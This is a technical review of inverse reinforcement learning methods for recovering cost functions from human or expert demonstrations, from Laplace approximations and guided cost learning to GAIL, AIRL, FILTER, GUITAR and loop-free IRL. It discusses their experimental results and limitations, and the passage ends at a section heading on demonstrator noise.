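Levine and Koltun simulated planar arms with two to eight links. The true reward had a peak in the middle of the workspace with four pits around it, and a penalty on large torques. The method had to recover this reward using 25 bump-shaped features on a regular grid and the squared torque. To score the result, they planned movements from 32 new starting states with the learned reward and measured how much less true reward these movements earned than the best ones.

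The method's computing time grew moderately with the number of links, and the quality of the learned rewards hardly changed. Soft value iteration on a grid was intractable beyond two links. Another method, which learns the value function V directly, took exponentially more time as links were added because it divided the actions into discrete levels.

The approximation also makes it possible to learn from demonstrations that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them but a very different choice might. For example, a skilled driver may take every turn perfectly and still choose a slow route. Levine and Koltun tested this on a two-dimensional navigation task with 4 to 64 examples. Their method converged to the correct behaviour with both globally and locally optimal examples. Grid-based maximum entropy did not converge to it when the examples were only locally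 optimal, however many were given.

Another version replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process. It needed more examples when the right terms were available, but on the two-link arm it was the only method that could learn the reward from the hand's position alone.

Levine and Koltun used this version for the driving test. They gave it sixteen 13-second recordings of people driving a simulated car in three styles, then planned movements with the learned rewards and compared them to recordings the method had not seen.

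| Style | Source | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind other cars (s) | Time close in front (s) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgating | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgating | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The three styles are easy to tell apart, and two of the learned speeds match the human ones almost exactly. However, the learned tailgater is 15% slower than the human one, and the learned evasive driver spends 60% more time close behind other cars. These statistics show that the driving looks similar, but not that the learned rewards are right, because nobody knows the human drivers' true rewards.

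### What a local view discards

Suppose a person can pass a box on the left at a cost of 2 or on the right at a cost of 1, and the two valleys in the cost are equally wide. Under the full Boltzmann model, the person goes left 27% of the time. Ten recordings that all go left would have a probability of about two in a million, so a global method would change the weights until left became cheaper. The Laplace approximation leaves out the right-hand route, so it would not assign the recordings a low probability for going left.

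Whether this is a strength depends on why the person went left. The local method correctly ignores the other side if the person never considered it. But if they were keeping away from a laptop on the right, the method ignores the most informative part of the recording, which is the choice of side. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that methods that assume global optimality can learn more from each example when the assumption is true.

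The Gaussian also fails to account for walls and boundaries. If a person with θ = 1 stops against the wall at 0.8, the Gaussian puts 66% of its probability on the far side of the wall. The textbook chapter shows the same problem with an autonomous vehicle. Movements sampled from the Gaussian drift further sideways the longer they last, and the edges of the road don't constrain them, because the most probable path doesn't touch the edges and so they don't affect the slope or curvature of the cost there. Planning again after every sampled step keeps the samples within the edges and separates them into two lanes, but the computation grows with the square of the number of steps.

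The cost terms must also be differentiable, so a term that jumps when the hand touches an object suits the method poorly.

### Estimating Z from random movements

Z is an integral, so a computer can estimate it by averaging over random movements. Draw M movements from a known density q and compute

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−C(sⱼ, w)) / q(sⱼ).

Each term of the sum is an importance weight. Dividing by q corrects for the sampler producing some movements more often than others. The expected cost terms are averages over the same samples, with each sample counted in proportion to its importance weight. The samples can come from running the robot or a simulator, so this approach doesn't need equations for the dynamics.

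The ideal q is the Boltzmann distribution, which makes all the importance weights equal, but it isn't available without Z. With any other q, a few samples may carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective number of samples, which is M times the squared mean of the weights divided by their mean square.

In the reaching example with θ = 1, the model's stopping points have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. 100 samples with the same standard deviation but centred on 1.5 are about as useful as 37 drawn from the model. If they are centred on the target at 2, they are less useful than two drawn from the model.

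Small mismatches between the sampler and the model multiply over a long movement. If a movement were 100 independent choices like this one, and the sampler were off by half a standard deviation in each, one effective sample would take about 70 billion draws. Sampling too narrowly is also dangerous, because a rare sample far from the centre gets an enormous importance weight. If the sampler's variance is at most half the model's, the weights have infinite variance.

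Early sampling methods chose q in advance. According to *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning samples uniformly, while path-integral methods sample near the demonstrations. Path-integral methods also make the cost of an action inversely proportional to the noise in it. If the action cost is quadratic, exp(−action cost) is then proportional to the density of that noise, so Z is, up to a constant, the average of exp(−state cost) over random runs of the system.

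Some researchers suggested leaving out the importance weights. In the reaching example, if the samples have exactly the model's distribution at θ = 1, the unweighted estimate of θ tends to 0.78. The samples already favour low-cost movements, so without the weights, part of the person's preference is attributed to the sampler and the learned cost is too flat.

Finn and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to recover a known distribution of movements from 40 demonstrations of a moving point mass. Without importance weights, their method got the average movement roughly right but greatly overestimated the variation. They measured the error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 273 for the full method, 726 without the entropy term in the planner, and 9,145 without importance weights.

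### Moving the samples towards low cost

Finn and colleagues' guided cost learning improves the sampler and the cost together. The robot runs its current controller a few times and adds the resulting movements to its stored samples. It then updates the cost, a neural network, using the demonstrations and all the samples so far. Finally, it improves the controller a little under the new cost and repeats the process. The samples shift towards movements that the current cost favours, which contribute most to Z. The objective for improving the controller also rewards variety, since otherwise the controller would settle on a single movement and stop sampling the others.

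Because the samples come from many successive controllers, the method sets q to the average of the controllers' densities. It also adds the demonstrations to the samples. Finn and colleagues report that when they left the demonstrations out, the network could lower the demonstrations' cost indefinitely without raising the estimate of Z, and often did.

Guided cost learning was tested on a PR2, a research robot with seven-joint arms, after people had guided its arm through each task 20 to 30 times. In the first task, placing a plate in a rack, guided cost learning succeeded every time after 90 sampled movements, while relative-entropy learning never succeeded with 100. In the second, pouring almonds into a cup, the controller that guided cost learning produced along with the cost got 84.7% of the almonds into the cup, against 10% for relative-entropy learning. But a new controller trained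 from scratch on the learned cost got only 34% into the cup.

The last figure matters most for inferring costs. The network's learned cost was right near the sampled movements but unreliable elsewhere, so it was good enough to train one controller but not to explain what the person wanted. Finn and colleagues accepted this limitation and suggested keeping the controller and discarding the cost. Later methods replaced the explicit estimate of Z with adversarial training, which belongs with the methods for unknown dynamics.

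### Shorter horizons

The importance weights vary less over a short stretch of movement. With the same mismatch of half a standard deviation per step, a 20-step stretch needs about 150 draws for each effective sample. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) therefore compares the model with the expert over windows of K steps instead of the whole task.

At each state along a simulated run, their method draws random action sequences of length K and weights them by their cost. It compares the weighted average of these sequences with what the expert did over the same K steps and adjusts the cost. The average also supplies the next action, so the same samples are used for planning and learning. The method needs a simulator that can restart from any state along the run.

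The choice of K mattered a great deal in a 1,000-step task on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. With K = 5, the score rose quickly but levelled off at about 1,100. With K = 20, it passed 3,000 in under a million simulator steps and ended at 3,072. With K = 100, it ended at 3,083 but took more than ten times as long to pass 3,000. A window that is too short presumably misses important consequences, such as a fall several steps later.

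Xu and colleagues prove that if the mismatch in every window is below ε, the distributions of visited states differ by less than T√(ε/2), so the error grows at most in proportion to the task length T. This difference cannot exceed 1, so for 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if ε is below two millionths. The experiments are better evidence for the method. With strong noise in the actions, it reached 96% of the expert's score on the hopping robot, against 43% for the best competitor, while without noise the two were about equal. However, the experts were trained controllers with added Gaussian noise, and human errors may have a different pattern.

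### Searching a coarse graph

Local methods also have a weakness when the robot plans with the learned cost. During learning, Levine and Koltun's approximation expands around a recorded movement, but there is no recording for a new kitchen. Byravan and colleagues point out that a planner starting from the wrong reference path may pass objects on the wrong side, and small improvements to the path will never correct this.

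They make the space of movements small enough for soft value iteration by building a graph of arm postures. They scatter the postures around the straight line from the start to the goal, more widely in the middle than at the ends, and connect each one to its nearest neighbours. A graph of 1,000 postures with five neighbours each has about 5,000 connections, whereas a grid for a seven-joint arm with 20 cells for each angle and each velocity would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ states. They replace each demonstration with the closest path through the graph, and soft value iteration gives the exact Z for paths on the graph. To plan a new movement, the robot finds a low-cost path on a new graph and smooths it with a local optimiser that uses the learned cost.

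The method learns the choice of route from people and leaves fine details such as smoothness to existing planners. Byravan and colleagues applied it to two seven-joint arms, with about 50 demonstrations per task from four people. The tasks included carrying a cup upright without passing over a laptop.

The graph introduces errors. It may contain no posture in which the cup is exactly upright, so even a perfect demonstration looks slightly tilted once it is mapped onto the graph. The method also assumes that people stay fairly close to the straight line. Because Z sums over paths on the graph, a region with more postures contributes more to Z, so the fitted weights probably depend somewhat on where the sampler placed the postures.

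### Replacing Z with a few planned movements

Random movements are often uninformative, especially if they all stay close to the demonstration. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, use movements from a forward solver instead. They replace Z with a short sum over the demonstration and the movements planned so far, sometimes only the latest one. Each iteration has three steps:

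1. Find the change in the weights that makes the demonstration most probable compared with the planned movements.
2. Solve the forward problem with the new weights.
3. Accept the change if the planned movement is now closer to the demonstration in its total cost or its cost terms. Otherwise, try a quarter of the change, up to ten times.

A bad early guess is useful. If the first weights ignore obstacles, the planned movement goes straight through them, and comparing it with the demonstration shows that obstacles matter.

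The short sum is a poor estimate of Z. In the reaching example, suppose the person stops at 1 and the search starts at θ = 0.01, so the solver plans a stop at 1.98. The planned stop costs 2.92θ − 1 more than the demonstration, so the demonstration's share of the two-movement sum keeps rising as θ grows. The real Z would prevent this because it also includes stops near 0, which have a low cost when θ is large. In this method, only the acceptance test and limits on the weights stop θ from growing indefinitely. When Mehrdad and colleagues removed the acceptance test, the penalty on large changes and the extra comparisons with parts of each movement, the method failed to recover a good cost on a simulated task with obstacles.

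The full method was compared with two earlier ones on a simulated seven-joint arm reaching around four boxes, with 37 cost terms. Iterative scaling is a sampling method that gradually sharpens the distribution over all its samples. The costs in the table are computed with the true weights and given in the paper's units.

| Method | Sampled movements | Time (s) | Cost on the same task | Cost with goal and boxes moved |
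|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimal observations | 14 | 22.4 | 8.6 | 365 |
| Iterative scaling | 55 | 50.6 | 8.9 | 394 |
| Path integral | 20 | 100.4 | 323 (missed the goal) | 380 (missed the goal) |
| True weights | | | 7.6 | 183 |

On the original task, the new method came within 14% of the best possible cost and took less than half as long as iterative scaling. In the changed scene, its cost was twice that of the true weights, but only the movement planned with the true weights hit the boxes, so they were evidently a poor standard there. A solver generated the demonstration, so the test had no human variability and the cost terms were correct. The method still solves the forward problem at least once per iteration, which makes it closer to a bilevel search with few outer steps than to Levine and Koltun's approximation.

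In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the vertical-bar pointing task, again with seven cost terms. They fitted ten reaches by one person from each of the five starting postures, with weights that were either fixed or different in each of six or eight segments of the reach. The table gives the average joint-angle errors in degrees.

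| Weights | Reaches used for fitting | Other reaches by the same person | Reaches by another person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 10.41 | 10.88 | 11.45 |
| Six segments | 6.43 | 7.71 | 7.87 |
| Eight segments | 5.60 | 7.02 | 8.19 |

Letting the weights vary clearly helped, even for a person whose reaches were not used in the fit. Going from six segments to eight reduced the error for the person whose reaches were used but slightly increased it for the other, which may be an early sign of overfitting. The difference could also be chance, since there was only one person in each role.

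The 2026 study of 15 people by Mehrdad and colleagues used the same algorithm with many more segments. It claims that the algorithm converges orders of magnitude faster than bilevel methods, but reports no computing times. Fitting a separate cost for each person and starting posture gave an average error of 9.6°. Fitting one cost per person, shared across postures, gave about 12.5°, no better than using one cost for everybody, so the starting posture mattered more than the person. A person's true cost should apply from any starting posture, so the increase in error suggests that the seven terms leave out something people care about.

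## Inferring costs when the robot has no model of the dynamics

Most of the methods so far need equations that predict the result of an action. A robot that pushes soft objects or walks on unfamiliar ground may not have them. It can still find a low-cost movement by reinforcement learning, which means repeatedly running a policy, recording its cost and changing the policy. The forward problem then becomes a reinforcement-learning problem that must be solved again for every candidate cost function. The main burden is now the number of interactions, which are the individual steps the robot takes in the world or in a simulator.

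### A game between a policy and a cost

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, treat the task as a game between two players. One player chooses the robot's policy π. The other, called the adversary, chooses a cost c from a fixed class and looks for the one that best separates the robot from the person. Written with costs instead of their rewards, the game is

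min over π, max over c, of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c),

where J is the expected total cost of a policy and π_E is the person's policy. If the robot gets this difference down to zero, it does at least as well as the person under every cost in the class, including the true one if the class contains it.

Suppose the person in the reaching example stops at 1 for a target at 2, and the weights on effort and accuracy are non-negative and sum to one. If the robot stops at 1.5, its effort term is 1.25 higher than the person's and its inaccuracy term is 0.75 lower, so the adversary puts all the weight on effort. If the robot then stops at 0.5, its effort term is 0.75 lower and its inaccuracy term is 1.25 higher, so the adversary puts all the weight on accuracy. Only a stop at 1 makes the difference in weighted cost zero for all weights. The equilibrium weights are (0.5, 0.5), which correspond to the true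 θ = 1, because under any other weights the robot could achieve a lower weighted cost than the person by stopping somewhere else.

Algorithms play this game in rounds. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning changes the cost a little in each round and then finds the best policy for it. Other methods choose the most damaging cost in each round and change the policy a little. In the example, a slowly changing cost settles at (0.5, 0.5). The most damaging cost keeps jumping between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the robot's stopping point moves slightly to either side of 1. A robot that planned with the last of these costs would stop at 0 or 2, although the policy trained alongside them stops almost exactly at 1.

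### When adversarial training leaves a usable cost

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, implements the game with neural networks. A classifier learns to distinguish the robot's states and actions from the person's, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to make the classifier fail. These two steps alternate, as in guided cost learning, but GAIL does not need to estimate Z. If training succeeds, the two sets of movements are indistinguishable, and the best classifier gives every state and action a probability of one half. Any cost computed from that classifier is the same everywhere, so GAIL yields a policy but no reusable cost.

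Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), published by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018, gives the classifier the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | x)),

where f is a learned function and π(a | x) is the probability that the robot's policy takes action a in state x. When D is one half everywhere, f equals the logarithm of π(a | x), which by then matches the person's. If the person follows the Boltzmann model at each step, −f is

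ℓ(x, a) + γE[V(next state)] − V(x),

which is the true cost ℓ plus potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. Shaping does no harm while the robot's body and surroundings stay the same. But a network that takes only x and a as inputs has the old dynamics built into it. If an engineer rewires a motor so that the command that moved the hand outwards now moves it inwards, the learned function still favours the old command.

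AIRL deals with this by splitting f into a term that depends only on the state and an explicit shaping term, then discarding the shaping term. The remaining term is the true cost up to a constant if the true cost depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the states are well enough connected. The effort term in the reaching example meets the first condition because it depends on where the hand stops. A penalty on torque, which is among the most common terms in studies of human movement, doesn't meet it because torque is an action.

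### How long exploration can take

GAIL and AIRL still have to search for low-cost movements by trial and error. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, standard methods need on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions to achieve at least half of the best possible reward, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps.

The proof uses a tree in which each sequence of actions ends at its own leaf. The person always takes the leftmost branch. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives nothing, so the robot learns nothing about where the reward is until it happens to reach that leaf. With two actions and 50 steps, the tree has 2⁵⁰ leaves, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At a million interactions per second, even one interaction per leaf would take 36 years. The adversary can also move the reward to a different leaf in the next round, so the robot may have to start its search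 again.

A real arm is easier to control than this tree, because similar torques lead to similar postures and most costs fall gradually towards the goal. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) still saw a milder form of the problem in simulation in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. During the first 100,000 interactions of a method that updates the policy in small steps, the adversary kept finding new differences between the learner and the expert, which increased the measured gap between them.

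The search is wasteful because these methods use the demonstrations to choose the cost but ignore them when searching for a policy. It also looks for a better policy than the robot needs. When the adversary puts all the weight on effort in the reaching example, the best stop is 0, but any stop between −1 and 1 costs no more than the person's. Ren and colleagues prove that doing as well as the person is enough. The robot's average shortfall under the true cost is at most its average shortfall under the adversary's costs, plus a term that vanishes as the rounds continue. Searching for the best movement in each round is slower and makes training less stable, since the best movement can change completely from one round to the next.

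### Starting from states the person visited

Swamy and colleagues use the demonstrations to shorten the search. Their first algorithm works backwards through the task:

1. Place the robot in a state that the person visited at the last step, and learn which action to take there.
2. Place it in a state from the step before, try random actions, and finish with the policy already learned for the last step.
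3. Repeat until the first step.

In the tree, the robot starts one step from the person's leaf and needs two tries to find out which action reaches it. Two tries at each of 50 steps make 100 tries, while the tree has 10¹⁵ leaves. If the adversary has put the reward at another leaf, the robot will probably miss it, as the person did.

In general, each iteration takes at most on the order of

log(|Π||F|/δ) × T³|A|²/ε²

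interactions, where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and costs, ε is the tolerated training error and 1 − δ the confidence. This is polynomial in T. A second algorithm learns one policy for the whole task instead of one per step, with the same bound for each iteration.

The drawback is that, for a given small training error, the loss can grow with T². Suppose a person walks 50 steps along a cliff and never falls, but the learned policy has a 5% chance of falling at the first step, after which it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step. Its expected loss is about 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Training starts are spread evenly over all 50 steps of the person's walk, and the policy is perfect from 49 of them, so the average training error is only 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. The loss is therefore T² times the training error, or 0.001 × 50². If every trial began at the true start, the measured error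 would be 0.05, and the loss would be only T times the error.

This growth also weakens the guarantee on interactions. Coming within half of the best reward in the 50-step tree requires ε = 0.0002. With 2⁵⁰ candidate policies and costs and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ interactions over the whole task, more than searching every leaf would take. At 100 steps it gives about 2 × 10¹⁹, far fewer than the tree's 10³⁰ leaves. The bound is evidently too loose to estimate how much work a particular robot needs, but it does show how the work grows with longer tasks.

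Behavioural cloning, which copies the person's actions directly, can also have errors that grow with T², and it requires no interaction. Swamy and colleagues use an example to show why trial runs are still worthwhile. A person walks along the middle of three rows, and only the bottom row is bad. Suppose the robot's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. A copied policy goes straight on at the first step, as the person did, so the robot sometimes ends up in the bottom row for good. A robot that tries out the rest of the walk learns to move up first, so that a slip takes it only to the middle row.

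### Mixing the two kinds of start

FILTER, Swamy and colleagues' practical method, starts each trial from one of the person's states with probability α and otherwise from the task's normal start. Starting from the person's states makes good movements easier to find, while starting normally exposes the mistakes that build up. The loss is at most the smaller of ε̄T² and ε̄_RL T, where ε̄ is the average error from the person's states and ε̄_RL is the average error from the normal start. This bound doesn't prove that the mixture is better than either kind of start alone, because a small error on the mixture doesn't guarantee a small error on each part. Swamy and colleagues say a stronger result is difficult to prove.

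Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on five simulated tasks, including walking bodies and a four-legged robot in a maze. Each learner had 25 demonstrations from expert policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the walking tasks, random actions sometimes replaced the learner's own. FILTER found good policies significantly faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. They report learning curves over ten runs but no single speed-up factor.

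For walking, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1, perhaps because the robot has to learn to accelerate from rest before it can match the expert's gait. In the mazes, α = 1 was best, but Ren and colleagues point out that the strongest maze results also relied on training with the demonstrated actions, which the 2023 paper did not mention explicitly. When they tested FILTER without that addition on a large maze, it got no reward.

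### Robots that cannot be reset

FILTER needs a simulator or some other way to reset the robot to any state, but nobody can place a real robot halfway through a jump at the right speed. Ren and colleagues replace these resets with hybrid training, which mixes the person's data with the robot's own, and offer two versions of it.

The first, HyPE, stores the demonstrations alongside the robot's trials and uses both to estimate Q, the expected cost of taking an action and then following the policy. The demonstrations include good states that the robot has not reached yet. HyPE works with ordinary reinforcement-learning software and never requires a reset. The proof that it needs fewer interactions relies on strong assumptions, including that the chosen class of Q-functions can represent the result of every Bellman update.

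The second, HyPER, uses the mixed data to fit a model of the dynamics and then resets the robot inside that model, so the real robot is needed only to test policies and collect data. The model's errors add a term that grows with T² to the performance bound, but the robot can reuse the model for other tasks in the same kitchen, since the dynamics stay the same when the cost changes.

On simulated walking tasks with 64 demonstrations and random disturbances, HyPE and HyPER both approached the expert's performance faster than FILTER and GAIL-style training, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. HyPER ran for 150,000 interactions, while the methods without a model ran for a million. In the large maze, HyPE learned something but did worse than behavioural cloning until resets in the real environment were added, after which it outperformed cloning. HyPER also outperformed cloning, without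 needing these resets, and matched it after about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets needed.

Hybrid training needs the demonstrator's actions as well as their states. Both can be recorded when the demonstrator is another controller or a person steering the same robot. Many recordings of people contain only states, but FILTER can learn from those alone. A team with only motion-capture data and a good simulator would therefore do better to start with FILTER.

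Another option is to penalise the policy for straying from a copy of the person's behaviour, which also narrows the search. This can fail when people do the task in several ways. If half of them pass a box on the left and half on the right, the copy may head for the middle, where the box is.

### Robots that cannot do what the person did

All of these guarantees assume that the robot can reproduce the person's behaviour. A robot with shorter arms, weaker motors or no sense of touch may be unable to. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that in this case, without further assumptions, the number of interactions can again be exponential. This holds even if the robot knows the true reward and can ask how good each of the expert's options is. An algorithm can still make good use of few demonstrations, but the one in the paper compares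 every pair of candidate policies, which is impossible when the policies are neural networks.

Their condition for doing better concerns how flexible the robot is. Take the states that the person visited, and compare the largest improvement that any action could bring with the largest improvement that one of the robot's possible policies could bring. The worst difference, over all policies and costs, is ε_Π. Their algorithm, GUITAR, then has a loss of at most

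Tε_Π + T²ε + T√(ln|F|/n),

where ε is the error of the reinforcement-learning step and n the number of rounds. More trials reduce the last two terms but not the first. The first grows in proportion to T as long as ε_Π doesn't grow with the length of the task, but ε_Π can be as large as T.

Starting from the person's states may also be a mistake. A robot that practises the second half of a backflip gains nothing if it can't do the first half. GUITAR can instead start the robot from states in other data, such as recordings of the robot's own mediocre attempts, while still inferring the cost from the demonstrations alone. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that this helps when the other data cover the states that the robot's best achievable policy would visit.

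In a simulated maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route, GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the task with a four-legged robot. Another test changed the lengths and joint ranges of simulated bodies, so the expert's postures no longer fitted and FILTER could not run. GUITAR learned faster there than a method that always began at the normal starting state. But in these main experiments, the extra data came from the best achievable policy, which is what the robot is supposed to find. Real data from a robot's earlier attempts would probably help less.

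A robot can find its best achievable policy and still infer the wrong cost. Suppose the robot's arm reaches only to 0.8, while the person stops at 1. At 0.8, the robot's effort cost is 0.36 lower than the person's and its inaccuracy cost is 0.44 higher. The adversary therefore puts all the weight on accuracy, and the robot's best reply is to stay at 0.8. Staying there is also the best it could do under the true cost, so its behaviour is right. But the equilibrium cost puts no weight on effort, and a robot with a longer arm that used this cost would reach to 2. The experiments above measured how well the policies performed, so they would not have detected this error.

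### Updating the cost before the policy is ready

Much of the computing time is spent fully optimizing a policy for a cost that will change in the next round. Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2022, improves the policy only slightly before each update of the cost. The update compares the observed and expected cost terms, as in the previous section, but takes the expected values from the partly optimized policy. If the cost changes slowly enough, the policy can stay close to optimal for the current cost.

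Suppose the robot in the reaching example moves only halfway to the best stop before each update, which raises θ by 0.3 times the difference between the robot's y² and the person's. The estimate starts at θ = 0.5, rises to 1.06 within five updates, and then settles back towards 1, even though the robot never fully solves the forward problem for the current θ.

A shorter inner loop doesn't guarantee a shorter total run time. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed nine methods on six simulated tasks, and the single-loop method was the slowest on all six, taking 9.5 to 18.5 hours. However, all methods ran for the same number of steps, so the timings don't account for any method that could have stopped early.

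IQ-Learn, published by Garg and colleagues in 2021, does away with the separate cost. It learns a soft Q-function from the demonstrations, and V then follows from Q by the soft minimum. The cost is what remains after subtracting the future:

ℓ(x, a) = Q(x, a) − γE[V(next state)].

In the two-step reach of the previous section, both first actions have Q = 1.87 and lead to states with V = 1.87. The cost of the first step is therefore zero, which is correct because only the final position has a cost.

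Because Q depends on the dynamics, demonstrations from cars with different tyres can share one cost but not one Q-function. Ren and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues therefore both doubt that methods that learn Q directly give consistent answers on mixed data. In Ren and colleagues' experiments with random disturbances, IQ-Learn did worse than behavioural cloning on some tasks and trained unstably on others. They suspect this is because it has to model the randomness implicitly. They note that the approach can work well where the dynamics never change, as in text generation.

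### Removing the loop

Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning, a method by Chen and colleagues, learns one quantity at a time and freezes it before learning the next, so it never trains a policy against a changing cost. Their formulas use rewards. The three stages below use costs instead, with the signs changed to match.

**Stage I: the slope of Q.** By learning to remove noise added to the demonstrated actions, a diffusion model learns the score, the direction in which a small change makes an action more probable for the person. If the person's actions follow the Boltzmann model, the score is minus the slope of Q with respect to the action, up to scale. A neural network can then learn a Q-function with these slopes. An extra term in the training loss gives each demonstrated action a lower Q-value than slightly altered versions of it, by a set margin. A regression then estimates V from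 Q.

In the reaching example with θ = 1 and β = 1, the score at a stop of 1.5 is −2, so the cost rises there with a slope of 2. The slope at any stop y is 4(y − 1), so the cost is 2(y − 1)² plus a constant. This calculation requires no planning, but the slopes do not determine the constant.

**Stage II** estimates the missing constant, whose true value is 2 for a target at 2 and 8 for a target at 4. In general, Q is missing an offset b(x) for each state, and in a task with several steps these offsets determine which states are worth reaching. A second network estimates b by requiring a value of zero in states where the task has ended and favouring small values for the costs implied by successive states. The method then estimates V again from the corrected Q.

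A wrong offset changes the cost by b(x) − γb(next state), which is potential-based shaping. The demonstrations can't rule out such a change, so many costs fit them, and the method selects among these by preferring small costs. Removing the offset made the results worse in the reported tests.

**Stage III: the cost.** A last network learns Q(x, a) − γV(next state) from the recorded transitions, after clipping extreme values.

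The benchmark tasks were navigating three simulated mazes of increasing size, completing four subtasks in a kitchen, pushing a T-shaped block into place, and manipulating a pen with a robot hand. The table compares training times with the fastest earlier method on each task. DRAIL is a version of GAIL that uses a diffusion model as its classifier, and CLARE learns from stored data without new trials.

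| Task | Fastest earlier method (hours) | Loop-free method (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small maze | AIRL, 1.38 | 0.43 | 3.2 |
| Medium maze | DRAIL, 2.65 | 1.07 | 2.5 |
| Large maze | DRAIL, 3.05 | 1.80 | 1.7 |
| Kitchen | DRAIL, 3.33 | 1.87 | 1.8 |
| T-shaped block | AIRL, 1.57 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Pen | CLARE, 3.79 | 1.71 | 2.2 |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as a speed-up of two to three times, which slightly overstates the gain for the large maze and the kitchen. The times include training the diffusion model but don't appear to include the reinforcement learning that a robot still needs before it can act on the learned cost, whereas AIRL already has a policy when it finishes.

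The study also checked the recovered costs themselves, which most work in this area does not do. The correlation between the recovered and true rewards averaged 0.77 over the six tasks. The next-highest average was 0.69, for the single-loop method, followed by 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. But a good correlation doesn't guarantee good behaviour. With the default settings, new policies trained on the recovered cost reached the goal 98% of the time in the small maze, but only 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one. The margin in Stage I also needs careful tuning, since halving or doubling it cut success in the small maze to about 60%.

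The method runs no new trials during training, but estimating V requires a second set of recordings in addition to the demonstrations. These must be collected using a reference policy, such as one that chooses actions at random. The choice of reference policy affects the result. On a simulated hopping robot, a Gaussian reference gave a return of 3,868 and a uniform one 3,413, while on a swimming robot the uniform reference was better, with a return of 285 against 208 for the Gaussian.

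The whole chain also depends on the expert being soft-optimal, meaning that its actions follow the Boltzmann model, and people may well depart from this model. Chen and colleagues could be sure how the expert chose its actions only in the tests with walking, hopping and swimming robots, where they sampled the demonstrations from trained policies. They say they could not verify how the expert chose its actions in the manipulation datasets.

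## Estimating how noisy the demonstrator is

The Boltzmann model treats all the scatter in a person's movements as random choice, but some of it has other causes. Muscles don't execute a planned reach exactly, and cameras don't record the hand's position exactly. An observer who attributes the scatter to the wrong cause can infer the wrong cost, even if the errors average to zero. Errors that always go in the same direction are a separate problem.

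### Three sources of scatter

In the reaching example, three random steps lie between the person's cost and the recorded number:

- Random choice: the person aims for a stop y₀. Under the Boltzmann model, y₀ has mean a/(1 + θ) and variance 1/(2β(1 + θ)).
- Motor variability: the hand actually stops at y, which is y₀ plus a motor error with variance σ_m².
- Measurement error: the sensor records z, which is y plus a sensor error with variance σ_s².

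If the three are independent, the recorded variance is

σ_s² + σ_m² + 1/(2β(1 + θ)).

Only the last term depends on the cost. Motor errors move the hand, so they affect the cost the person incurs, and the person may plan around them. Sensor errors exist only in the recording, so they don't affect that cost and the person doesn't react to them.

If motor errors are the same size everywhere, none of the three sources of scatter shifts the average stopping point, so matching the average gives the right θ whatever the mixture. The mixture does affect likelihood methods, because they also use the scatter. It also matters for a robot working nearby, which has to allow for scatter in the hand's position but not for scatter added by the camera.

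Suppose the recorded stops have mean 1 and variance 0.5, of which 0.05 comes from the sensor, 0.2 from the muscles and 0.25 from random choice with β = 1. Repeating the reach measures only the total variance. An engineer can find the sensor's share by recording a clamped marker many times. The sensor's errors may be larger when it tracks a moving hand, so a second, independent sensor is a useful check. Because the two sensors' errors are independent, the covariance of their readings is the variance of the hand's actual stops, 0.45.

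Separating motor noise from randomness in choice requires changing the cost. Suppose a payment for accuracy doubles the accuracy weight and leaves the effort weight alone. The average stop moves from 1 to 1.33, which confirms the doubling. The variance due to choice falls from 1/(4β) to 1/(6β), while the motor variance stays the same. If the recorded variance falls from 0.5 to 0.417, the difference of 0.083 equals 1/(12β), so β = 1. Choice then accounts for 0.25 of the original variance, and motor noise for the other 0.25.

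This takes a lot of data, because the difference is twice its standard error only after about 490 reaches under each condition. The calculation also assumes that the payment doesn't change motor variability, but people can reduce it by tensing opposing muscles in the arm.

A recording of the whole movement can also help distinguish sensor error from motor error, because a motor error displaces the hand until the person corrects it, while a sensor error in one frame doesn't affect the next.

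### What β measures

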